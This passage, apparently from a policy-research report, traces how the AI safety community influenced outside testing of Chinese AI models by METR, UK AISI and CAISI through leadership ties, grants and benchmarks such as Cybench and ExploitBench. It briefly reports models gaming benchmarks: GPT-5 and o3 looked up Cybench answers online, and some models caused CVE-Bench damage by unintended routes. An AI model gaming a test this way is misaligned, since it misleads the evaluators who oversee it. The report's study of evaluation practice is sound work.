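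Irving helped to shape the institute, but his appointment does not explain why it began testing. By the same account, tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards already made up most of its technical work when he started in April 2024. Before accepting the job, he asked what he would do if others were already handling evaluations, and ended up listing research topics on a whiteboard. He now spends most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and also advises on evaluations.

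Staff lists may not show all of the community's help. The Frontier AI Taskforce said in its second report that, without its knowledge, AI researchers had been urging people in their networks to join. A recruit who applied because a friend at a safety organisation recommended the job would look like any other applicant on paper.

### The US institute

The United States set up its own institute at about the same time as Britain, inside NIST and at President Biden's direction. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put the British institute's budget at about ten times the American one's, which implies that the American institute had about $13 million.

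Christiano joined as head of AI safety in April 2024. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named four other new leaders the same day: Adam Russell as chief vision officer, Rob Reich as senior adviser, Mark Latonero as head of international engagement, and Mara Campbell as chief of staff and acting chief operating officer. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, had been announced in February.

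Christiano's record is easy to code. He had led a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, then founded ARC and advised ARC Evals. NIST's announcement lists the other six leaders' new posts but not their earlier careers, so someone working from it alone would have to mark all six "unknown". Looking up those careers would take a few hours and narrow the range a great deal.

Christiano's post was important for testing, but the government had created the institute and appointed its director and chief technology officer before he arrived. The institute, now CAISI, changed its leadership in 2026, so his appointment is better evidence about its early plans than about who decided to test Kimi K3.

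### Counting the leaders

The table shows the results of applying the procedure to these organisations. The counts are judgments based on the sources above. The lower number in each range includes only people with a documented tie to the community, and the higher number adds everyone whose record is unclear.

| Organisation and date | Leaders coded | Inside the narrow boundary | Inside the broad boundary |
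|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, 2023 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK taskforce, September 2023 | 5 | 0–4 | 1–4 |
| UK AISI, May 2024 | 6 | 1–5 | 2–5 |
| US institute, April 2024 | 7 | 1–7 | 1–7 |

The three people counted for ARC Evals are Barnes and her two advisers. The five counted for the taskforce are Hogarth, Ilott, Gal, Krueger and Rajkumar. Only Krueger had a documented record of work on alignment, and Ilott's career was plainly in other fields. Hogarth had written about the danger of "God-like AI", but it is debatable whether an entrepreneur's article counts as work on catastrophic risk, so he appears only in the higher figures. For May 2024, Irving, Summerfield and Leung replace Krueger and Rajkumar. Leung falls inside both boundaries because she helped to found GovAI, and Irving falls inside the broad one.

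METR's origins in the AI safety community are beyond serious dispute. There is much less evidence for the two government testers. At least one leader in each had a strong tie to the community, which could account for anything from a small minority to most of the rest. Describing all three testers as founded by the safety community presents the top of these ranges as fact.

Adding the rows together can count the same person more than once. Without the taskforce, the lower figures in the narrow column add up to five but describe four people, because Christiano appears at both ARC Evals and the US institute. He would appear a third time if the count included Britain's advisory board. Bak-Coleman's map has the same problem when used to measure influence, because Hedley alone adds several lines to it. Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer, likewise sits on METR's board and was a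 founding adviser to Transluce, another testing organisation. A total for several testers should count each person once and state separately how many testers that person connects.

Someone who advised three testers is only one source of talent, but the overlap still matters because the three may have made similar choices about what to measure. If they did, they are weaker evidence that testing would have developed independently in several places.

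A former job at an AI company can also mislead. Irving counts as a member under the broad boundary because he led safety teams and said he joined out of concern about the risks. His employers' names alone would not be enough. By the same rule, the taskforce's researchers from Microsoft stay "unknown" until their work there is known. Summerfield began collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up, and treating every DeepMind connection as membership would raise the lower broad figure for May 2024 from two to three. An Oxford affiliation can mislead in the same way, because the university housed the Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI began, as well as Gal's machine-learning group and Summerfield's neuroscience work.

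Using a later list of leaders, donors or staff to describe an organisation's founding can make the AI safety community's share of the credit look too large or too small. Using the British taskforce's leaders from May 2024 instead of September 2023 would wrongly suggest that a co-founder of GovAI was in charge of its technology from the start. METR would appear to have begun with money from Pew, Packard and the British government if its current donors were mistaken for its early ones. METR's staff page now lists 25 people in technical posts, whereas ARC Evals described itself as a small team of employees and contractors, so many of the 25 probably had no part in METR's early decisions.

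### What alumni counts leave out

Training programmes are another route from the community into testing organisations. The best known is MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years. About 80 per cent of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10 per cent have co-founded safety start-ups. One of these start-ups, Apollo Research, became a partner of the British taskforce. MATS mentors have included staff from UK AISI and METR.

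These figures don't show how many alumni went to UK AISI, CAISI or METR. Work in "safety or security" could be at a government tester, a university or a safety team at Anthropic, and only work at a tester would be directly relevant to outside tests of DeepSeek or Moonshot. A useful count would give the number of alumni at each tester on a given date, their posts and the size of the technical team.

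The size of the team matters because a few alumni can make up a large share of a small organisation. Suppose, for illustration, that six MATS alumni worked at UK AISI when it had 30 technical researchers. They would be about 1 per cent of the programme's fellows but 20 per cent of the institute's researchers.

Surveys of alumni are more detailed but less representative. *Where do MATS alumni go?* draws on 123 replies to a survey from the third quarter of 2025, and warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The survey also asked what difference MATS had made to respondents' careers. They can only guess what they would have done without it, and people who enjoyed a programme may overestimate what it did for them.

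Even a simple category such as "works on AI capabilities", meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful, can be hard to apply. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who chose that label for their current work. Two were training models at Anthropic, and one of them also did alignment research. The third was at an incubator for AI safety start-ups, which most people would categorise differently. An earlier version of the analysis listed five people in the capabilities category.

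GovAI focuses more directly on government. In 2025 it hosted cohorts in both Washington and London for the first time, which brought its trainees close to the two institutes that tested Kimi K3. Leung, who helped found GovAI, reached the top of a government tester, but a founder's career is weak evidence of what usually happens to trainees.

Adding up different programmes' alumni would count many people twice, which could overstate how many researchers the programmes have supplied to testers. One informal review of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI, found that 139 of the people had done at least one other fellowship, and each programme might reasonably list them as alumni.

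### How much each kind of tie can show

A founder's tie to the AI safety community is usually the strongest evidence that the community influenced what a tester does. Barnes decided to test whether models could replicate on their own when the models she tried could barely manage the first few steps. A founder from a cybersecurity firm might have started with hacking, and one from a university might have written a set of exam questions. But the tie doesn't prove that nobody else would have measured autonomy later.

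The case for crediting the community with a junior researcher's work is weaker, because another applicant might have done the job equally well. METR recruits from several sources. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes hiring from leading PhD programmes and giving permanent posts to some of its best contractors.

Good candidates are sometimes scarce. Barnes wrote that METR's main constraint was finding excellent researchers and engineers, and that AI companies' rising pay made recruitment harder. The British taskforce said its hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join the government. It could not match the companies' salaries, so it appealed to candidates' sense of mission. People who already worry about catastrophic AI risk are more likely to accept lower pay for such work. The community may therefore have made a difference by creating a pool of willing candidates, even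 if each could have been replaced by another.

Early money can decide whether an organisation exists at all, and a small sum may be enough. By July 2022 ARC had received $260,000 from Open Philanthropy, less than 2 per cent of METR's later $17 million. But an untested project could hardly have attracted the Audacious Project's donors in 2022, and by 2024 METR had published work to show them. One effective altruist who replied to Barnes's appeal thought the Audacious grant suggested that METR could now raise money elsewhere, and tentatively advised individual effective altruists to give to other causes. If METR could raise money elsewhere, the community's recent donations to it, however large, made less difference than the community's early support.

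The British government's initial £100 million for UK AISI, about $127 million, was more than seven times METR's share of the Audacious grant. If credit depended only on funding, the government would get nearly all the credit for UK AISI, and the safety community almost none.

An institute's funder does not necessarily set its agenda, however. In her 2023 talk, Barnes said she hoped to develop good safety standards and get some friendly companies to adopt them before governments became heavily involved. Policymakers could then make the standards compulsory, and she thought they would gladly use work that others had already done. A few months later, the British taskforce announced that it would work closely with her team ahead of the Bletchley Park summit. The government's plan for the new institute included tests of whether AI systems could replicate autonomously or deceive the people overseeing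 them.

The order of events fits Barnes's strategy, and it is reasonable to think the community influenced this part of the plan. But it was only one of four priorities, alongside misuse (such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons), harms to society, and the strength of the safeguards built into AI systems. For misuse, the government intended to draw heavily on expertise inside and outside the state, and it argued that only governments could run tests that required very sensitive knowledge. For social harms, it named the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute among the groups whose work it would build on. The tests of autonomy and deception are therefore the ones whose origins most need checking one by one.

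## Tracing the tests: who wrote, built and paid for each benchmark

Four CAISI reports on Chinese models, published between December 2025 and July 2026, concentrate on hacking, programming, science and mathematics. One was published jointly with UK AISI. None of the four includes tests of self-replication or deception, the kinds most likely to have come from the safety community. The community could still have influenced the reports by writing the benchmarks, paying for them or building the software that runs them.

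The best place to start is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), because its appendix describes each benchmark and usually names the developer.

### Auditing the GLM-5.2 report

The table records who wrote each benchmark, who paid for it, what software it ran on and whether it measures a dangerous capability. The software is Inspect, UK AISI's free program for running evaluations. A government or company that wrote its own benchmark is also listed as its funder, which is an assumption. "Not traced" means that no acknowledgement or funder's statement shows who paid. The last two rows are older benchmarks for which CAISI gives no GLM-5.2 score, but it still uses other models' results on them in its comparisons.

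| Benchmark | What it tests | Author | Funder | Ran on Inspect | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning a known software flaw into an attack | Carnegie Mellon | API credits from Anthropic and OpenAI; other funding not traced | Yes | Yes |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | CAISI, from Arizona State challenges | US government | Yes | Yes |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | CAISI | US government | Yes | No |
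| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes | No |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes | No |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | New York University | Not traced | Not stated | No |
| SMT 2025, OTIS-AIME 2025, PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | CAISI, from contest questions | US government | Not stated | No |
| HijackEval | Resisting instructions planted in emails and files | CAISI | US government | Not stated | No |
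| Cyber and biology safeguards (two sets) | Refusing harmful requests | CAISI | US government | Not stated | Debatable |
| Cybench (older) | Hacking puzzles | Stanford | Open Philanthropy | Not stated | Yes |
| CVE-Bench (older) | Attacking flawed web applications | University of Illinois | Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences | Not stated | Yes |

CAISI ran twelve benchmarks on GLM-5.2 and wrote eight of them itself. None of the twelve has a confirmed grant from the safety community.

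The two safeguard sets are hard to classify. The cyber set contains 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The biology set measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. Both therefore measure a model's willingness to help more than its ability. Counting them as dangerous-capability tests would raise the total from two to four but would not add any funding from the AI safety community.

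CAISI used ExploitBench in both of its July 2026 reports. Lee and Brumley (2026) built the benchmark from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then tries to turn the flaw into an attack. It can earn up to 16 flags for steps that range from reaching the faulty code, to crashing V8, to reading or changing its memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. To check whether an attack can read memory, the grader places a random number there that the attack must return. It repeats this over several rounds with a different memory layout each time, so a memorised answer fails.

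GLM-5.2 collected 21.4 per cent of the flags in CAISI's test, compared with 57.2 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CTF-Archive has 285 puzzles in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 per cent of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 per cent.

Nothing known about ExploitBench's origins connects it to the safety community. Lee works at Carnegie Mellon, and Brumley works there and at the security company Bugcrowd. They say that Anthropic gave them credits to run its models but took no part in the measurements. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that OpenAI gave credits too. The security industry had its own reasons to care about working exploits, since Google already offered $10,000 for one against a deployed version of V8, even if it used a known flaw.

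Lee and Brumley also ran their own outside tests on developers with few ties to the AI safety community. The nine models they tested included Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. GLM 5.1 gained some control over V8's memory on 3 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K2.6 on none, though Kimi did so on 3 when the software gave it guidance during the task. Counting Anthropic as part of the community gives little reason to attribute the tests of these Chinese models to the community, because Anthropic's credits paid for runs of its own models.

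Most of the report's unwelcome results for Z.ai also came from the benchmarks that CAISI and Carnegie Mellon wrote. On GPQA, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent, about four points below the best American model. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it scored 41.7 per cent, compared with 80.1 per cent for Mythos Preview. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was roughly as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then about half a year old, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no hacking results of its own. If Z.ai reacted to anything in the report, it probably reacted to findings that the community had not paid for.

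### Following the grants

The community's money reached government testing mainly through one call for proposals. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited researchers to build benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Open Philanthropy wanted early warning of agents that could replace people in major professions, speed up AI research or kill thousands of people. It expected to make grants of $300,000 to $3 million each and closed the call in July 2024 after spending $25 million.

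Two of the grants went to university teams working on hacking. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,937,000 for Stanford, where Percy Liang was to lead work on a cybersecurity benchmark, and $800,000 for Daniel Kang's project at the University of Illinois. Together they come to about $3.7 million, or 15 per cent of the call. Neither announcement identifies the benchmark being funded, so an auditor needs a second document to match each grant to its benchmark.

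The evidence that the grant funded Cybench is strong. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry, Dulepet and colleagues (2024) thank Open Philanthropy for funding the work and say that Liang led and managed the project. Coefficient Giving also gives Cybench as an example of a benchmark it funded through the 2023 call. Some of the $2.9 million may have paid for BountyBench, a later security benchmark by Liang and several of the same researchers, so it isn't necessarily what Cybench cost.

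The match for CVE-Bench is a little weaker. Its developers, Kang among them, acknowledge partial support from Open Philanthropy and from Schmidt Sciences, a general science funder. They don't say which Open Philanthropy grant they mean. It is probably the $800,000 one, but only the funder is confirmed. The developers also thank the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, for contributing to the benchmark.

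The remaining $21.3 million should stay unassigned until similar evidence turns up. If CAISI's reports use another agent benchmark that appeared after 2023, its subject and date alone do not show that the call funded it.

Coefficient Giving stated in its 2025 call for further proposals that the British and American institutes had used Cybench and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A funder has an interest in reporting such successes, but this claim is specific and easy to check. However, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institutes early access to those models, so these were not outside tests. The relevant evidence for developers with few ties to the safety community is that CAISI later ran Cybench on models from DeepSeek and Moonshot without needing either company's help.

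The rules of the 2023 call help explain why the confirmed community money appears only among the hacking tests. Open Philanthropy wanted tests like these, in which an agent attacks a computer system. It excluded sets of self-contained questions, such as GPQA and the mathematics contests. It also excluded tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists planted instructions, which would have ruled out HijackEval and both safeguard sets.

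### Whether the community's share fell

Comparing the GLM-5.2 report with four others shows how CAISI's choice of benchmarks changed. The table covers only capability benchmarks, not tests of safeguards, hijacking or censorship. The figures for community funding are minimums because the funders of several academic benchmarks have not been traced.

| Report | Capability benchmarks | Written by CAISI | Confirmed community money | Dangerous-capability benchmarks | Of those, confirmed community money |
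|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | 13 | At least 3 | 2 | At least 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2 | Not stated | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first row has to be pieced together from several sources. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, of which 13 measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST's summary does not list them, but CAISI's later reports refer readers to the full DeepSeek evaluation for descriptions of eleven capability benchmarks, including Cybench and CVE-Bench. That leaves two of the 13 unidentified. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*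 confirms that CAISI ran Cybench and reports scores of 40 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1 and 74 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.

In its December report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI based all its conclusions about hacking on Cybench and CVE-Bench. Kimi scored 40.0 per cent on Cybench, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, and 50.5 per cent on CVE-Bench, against DeepSeek's 36.7. GPT-5 scored 73.5 and 65.6. Through these two benchmarks, the safety community's money helped produce a finding about a developer with few ties to the community. CAISI published that finding within weeks of the model's release.

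Five months later, neither benchmark appeared in the results. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking ability only on CTF-Archive, and estimated a score of 32 per cent from a subset of the tasks. It judged the model to be about eight months behind the leading American ones, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had put it roughly level with models about two months old. CAISI attributed the difference partly to tests that the public could not see, including PortBench.

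NIST describes only a few tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3, because the way the model was hosted limited what the two governments could run. One was ExploitBench. Kimi K3 did not reach the top flag (running code of the attacker's choice) on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on 20 on average. The other was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers with a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the route once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. NIST does not say who built the network or paid for it.

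The community's confirmed share of the hacking tests therefore fell from two of two in December 2025 to none of one in May 2026. The May figure is firm because CAISI wrote CTF-Archive. The two July figures could rise if evidence emerges that a grant from the community funded ExploitBench or The Last Ones.

The fall happened partly because governments built their own tests. CAISI wrote two of the eight capability benchmarks in the December report and five of the nine in each of the next two reports. Outside the capability tests, CAISI ran its early experiments on hijacked agents with AgentDojo, a free test from researchers at ETH Zurich, but by July 2026 it had its own private test, HijackEval. The agency still seems to use good outside tests when it finds them. It added ExploitBench, which came from a university, less than two months after Lee and Brumley published it.

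The older benchmarks had also developed faults. In November 2025, CAISI reviewed its own records and found that GPT-5 had solved Cybench puzzles three times, and o3 once, by looking up answers online. On CVE-Bench, several models had produced the required damage without using the intended flaw. GPT-4o, for example, sent a server endless random data until the server stopped responding. By then CAISI was using a private version of CVE-Bench that included some of its own tasks, so even the December result wasn't entirely a product of the original grant.

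CVE-Bench was becoming too easy as well. Lee and Brumley cite an early best score of 13 per cent, and *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90 per cent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. High scores can't be the whole explanation, though, because CAISI kept other benchmarks on which leading models scored near the maximum. In the GLM-5.2 report, GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 per cent on GPQA and 100 per cent on OTIS-AIME. CAISI did, however, also use GPQA to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly, by comparing its own result with the one Z.ai had published.

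CAISI doesn't explain in its reports why it dropped the two benchmarks. Faulty tasks, rising scores and a growing number of government tests probably all contributed, but five reports are too few to show how much each one mattered. The community's grants helped CAISI most in 2025, before it had many hacking tests of its own.

### Old benchmarks in new results

Cybench and CVE-Bench still influence CAISI's conclusions through the charts that compare models over time. CAISI makes these charts with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

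p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. Each extra 400 points on the chart's scale multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model rated 400 points above a task has a 91 per cent chance.

The method can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as the sets of benchmarks overlap. Suppose an older model was tested on Cybench and CTF-Archive, and a newer one on CTF-Archive and ExploitBench. Their CTF-Archive results put both models on one scale. The Cybench scores also help to place the older model on that scale, which affects the trend line readers use to judge the newer one.

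CAISI used 15 benchmarks for its overall chart in the GLM-5.2 report: the nine capability benchmarks it ran on GLM-5.2 and six older ones. The AI safety community is confirmed to have funded two of the 15. Counting by authorship as well adds a third, Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety helped create. CAISI made a separate chart for hacking, and two of the four benchmarks the report names for it are Cybench and CVE-Bench.

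Half of the benchmarks may have more or less than half of the influence on the chart. GLM-5.2's position depends mostly on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, and CAISI has not shown how much the chart would change without the older scores. Removing them would probably matter most for models from 2024 and 2025, which have few other scores.

### Counting shared software

UK AISI's Inspect is a single program that can support many tests. It includes a ready-made scaffold called a ReAct agent, which has the model reason before each action. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, it used this agent for the tests that required a model to act. It also ran FrontierScience from a version already written for Inspect. At least five of the twelve benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report therefore ran on British government software.

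| What an estimator counts in the GLM-5.2 report | Share with a link to the community |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that CAISI ran | 0 of 12 |
| Capability benchmarks, including older ones | 2 of 15 by funder, 3 of 15 by funder or author |
| Dangerous-capability benchmarks that CAISI ran | 0 of 2 |
| Dangerous-capability benchmarks, including older ones | 2 of 4 |
| Benchmarks known to have run on Inspect | At least 5 of 12, if UK AISI counts as part of the community |

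The condition in the last row is a large one, since anywhere from one to five of UK AISI's six leaders could fall inside the narrow boundary. Counting Inspect as a community product means choosing the top of that range and assuming that the leaders with community ties were responsible for the software, which a list of leaders can't show.

The community did help Inspect spread. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving encouraged applicants to make their benchmarks work with Inspect and offered to pay for converting existing tests to it. It also thanked UK AISI's Geoffrey Irving, among others, for comments on the draft, which is evidence of contact between the funder and the institute. But the call came after Inspect existed, so it does not show that the community caused anyone to build it.

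The software used to run a benchmark can also affect the score, so whoever decides how to run it has some influence over the result, even if somebody else wrote the tasks. CAISI rewrote ExploitBench for Inspect and adjusted the agent to match the original closely. It also switched on AutoNudge, which appears to be the coaching that Lee and Brumley tested separately. In Lee and Brumley's own runs, coaching raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control over V8's memory from 13 to 22, but cut the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8. GLM-5.2's published score on ExploitBench is 21.4 per cent in one of the two July reports and 24 per cent in the other.

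Still, CAISI could have run most of these tests without Inspect. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to work with other companies' agent programs, and a government agency can write its own software to give tasks to a model. Inspect probably saved CAISI weeks of work and made its results easier to compare with Britain's, but it does not deserve full credit for all five tests.

### Why a grant is weaker evidence than a commission

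A sponsor who commissions a test decides that it should exist and what it should measure. CAISI wanted a programming test that no model could have seen in training, so it built PortBench. PortBench would almost certainly not exist without that decision. A grant to an academic is weaker evidence of influence because the academic may already have wanted to build the test, and might have found the money elsewhere or built a smaller version a few months later.

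Cybench might have appeared without Open Philanthropy's money. Zhang and colleagues record that Liang and the law professor Daniel Ho led the first discussions, and that Zhang conceived and designed the project with advice from faculty. The puzzles came from four hacking competitions that had already published them. Other researchers were building similar benchmarks at the time, including a team that used puzzles from a New York University competition, and UK AISI had already tested models on school and university puzzles. The paper came out in August 2024, nine months after Open Philanthropy opened its call for proposals, so the work may have been under way before the money arrived.

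The money may nevertheless have made Cybench harder and larger than it would otherwise have been. The puzzles in InterCode-CTF, an earlier benchmark, took its authors an average of 3.5 minutes each, while Cybench's hardest puzzles took the fastest competition teams several hours. The Cybench paper lists contributions from 27 people, many of whom prepared and checked individual puzzles, which is the kind of work a grant can pay for. A less ambitious Cybench might have been too easy to be useful to CAISI by late 2025.

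CVE-Bench raises the same doubt. Its developers needed 5 to 24 hours to set up and reproduce each of the 40 attacks, or 200 to 960 hours in all. The lower figure is five weeks' work for one person, and a university group could perhaps have paid for that from another source. Schmidt Sciences was already contributing, and the US AI Safety Institute was interested enough to help.

Open Philanthropy's call was unusually specific, which places it somewhere between an ordinary grant and a commission. Open Philanthropy asked for realistic tasks with serious consequences and a scoring system that would show gradual progress, such as partial credit. Cybench breaks some of its puzzles into smaller steps so that graders can see how far a model got. This fits the request, but Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to Zhang and Perry, and researchers who test weak models on hard puzzles have their own reasons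 to want partial credit.

An estimator can use probabilities to express the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a grant-funded benchmark had a 60 per cent chance of appearing in similar form and at about the same time without the grant, and that a commissioned benchmark had a 10 per cent chance without the commission. The funder's expected contribution is then 0.4 of a benchmark in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Counting each as a whole benchmark would more than double the credit for the grant.

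The 60 per cent is the weak point in such a calculation, because the acknowledgements show only that Open Philanthropy paid. Better records could improve the figure. A dated proposal would show whether the Stanford team had planned Cybench before November 2023, and a rejection from another funder would suggest that the team could not have found the money elsewhere.

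## Estimating what testing would have looked like without the community

We don't know whether Stanford would have built Cybench without Open Philanthropy's money, and the same doubt applies to outside testing more broadly. Nobody can observe a world in which the safety community never took up testing, so any claim about that world is a judgment. That judgment is easier to make, and to criticise, when it is split into four questions. Would anyone have tested models from developers with few ties to the community, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai? When would the tests have started? What would they have measured? How good would they have been?

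DeepSeek would have faced outside tests of its models without METR, but those tests probably wouldn't have covered autonomy. Two security companies published tests within two weeks of R1's release in January 2025, well before METR's report in March. The companies tried to make the models answer harmful requests, while METR measured how long a task R1 could complete by itself. Without METR, readers would have learned that spring that DeepSeek's models were easy to misuse, but probably nothing about how much they could do on their own.

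Anyone making this estimate also has to decide what to remove from history. Several founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had an early interest in the dangers of advanced AI. If the whole community had never existed, those companies might not exist either, AI might have developed more slowly, and there might be no R1 to test. Working that out is a much harder question about the history of AI. For testing norms, it is better to keep the companies and their models as they were, and to suppose that from the start of 2022 nobody in the community ran tests, paid for them or wrote benchmarks.

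### Why removing the community does not leave a gap

Suppose a government institute has ten technical posts and people from the safety community fill four of them. Without the community, the institute would still have the money for those four posts and would advertise them to other people. It might fill three with slightly less suitable candidates and leave one empty. The institute would then lose one researcher and some skill, although someone counting from the staff list would credit the community with four researchers.

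Other groups can take up a topic in the same way. A university group that thought of measuring AI autonomy in 2024 could see that METR was already doing it, and might sensibly have chosen something else. Without METR, that group might have gone ahead. The community's work can therefore make it hard to tell who else would have done it.

The community may also have led others to start testing. A company can test a model more cheaply if someone has already published a benchmark, and a minister can set up an institute more easily if specialists are ready to join it. Some testers who look independent today might never have started without that help, so present-day testing is weak evidence of what would have happened without the community. Better evidence comes from testing done before the community took it up, or by testers it had little chance to influence.

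### Other sources of outside testing

National-security demand is the strongest alternative explanation for tests of Chinese models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to MeriTalk. The plan, published that July, directed CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to look for security flaws in adversaries' AI systems.

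The evaluation's contents fit that order. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost 35 per cent more on average than a comparable American model and repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. A tester worried mainly about catastrophe would have little reason to measure price or political slant. Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

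However, the White House's Action Plan gave its order to an agency that had existed since November 2023 and already had staff who could carry it out. Paul Christiano had led part of their work. Without the earlier institute, the government would have had to assemble a team first.

By late 2026 Congress wanted these tests too. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party opened a joint investigation in April and published their report in November. They received classified briefings, as well as documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. The chairmen compared Chinese AI models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after the House intelligence committee warned against it in 2012. They thought the models could be worse, because anyone can copy a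 model, adapt it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

The report is weaker evidence about a world without the community than it first appears, because part of the chairmen's alarm came from tests. They cited NIST's finding that a model from Z.ai, which they call by its former name Zhipu, was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. They also cited an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks. Without such tests, Congress would have had less to be alarmed about. The Huawei warning is better evidence, because it came a decade before the community began testing language models. Given that history, Congress would very likely have taken an interest in DeepSeek even without the community.

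Huawei's case also suggests that this interest would have led to government action, but not necessarily to published tests. Congress eventually spent $5 billion on replacing the equipment, and the government later restricted new foreign-made drones because of similar worries about the Chinese manufacturer DJI. Neither measure required anyone to publish scores, and the committees attached a classified annex to their own report. National-security demand would probably have led someone to examine Chinese models, but a testing norm also requires published results.

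NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000 and has a tradition of publishing the results. In 2019 it reported how accuracy varied between demographic groups for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The developers submitted the software, so these were not outside tests, but NIST named the developers and ranked their products. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, dates NIST's work on "frontier AI" to the first Trump administration. That is generous, since the large language models the term now describes had barely appeared when the administration ended in January 2021.

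NIST still writes guidance on measurement that has little to do with catastrophe. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method that helps organisations design tests for their own purposes. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes another draft, published by CAISI, that aims to make benchmark results more valid and easier to reproduce. CAISI's staff may have brought some of those ideas with them, but an agency that specialises in measurement would have cared about valid results anyway, though it might have been slow. The comment period alone for the four-stage method was about two months, longer than Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been public when CAISI published its assessment of the model.

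Research on AI ethics provides the clearest early example of an outside test. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months that made fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, did worse.

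Buolamwini and Gebru tested a Chinese developer's product and published a comparison with its American rivals years before METR existed, so the safety community did not invent outside testing. But they were looking for discrimination, and the researchers who followed them would probably have tested language models for bias long before testing whether they could help with cyberattacks.

They could not have counted on governments to continue that work. Britain's institute changed its name from Safety to Security in February 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and security. From his reading of the announcement, he thought the institute also appeared to have dropped the danger of humans losing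 control of AI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that the focus had been on security from the start. If he is right, national-security demand could explain more of the institute's work than its original name suggests.

### Testers with weaker ties to the community

Commercial security testing and academic benchmarking are easier to assess than the other possible origins of outside testing, because companies and universities have already tested Chinese models. Their work can serve as a comparison group that roughly shows what people with few links to the safety community test on their own.

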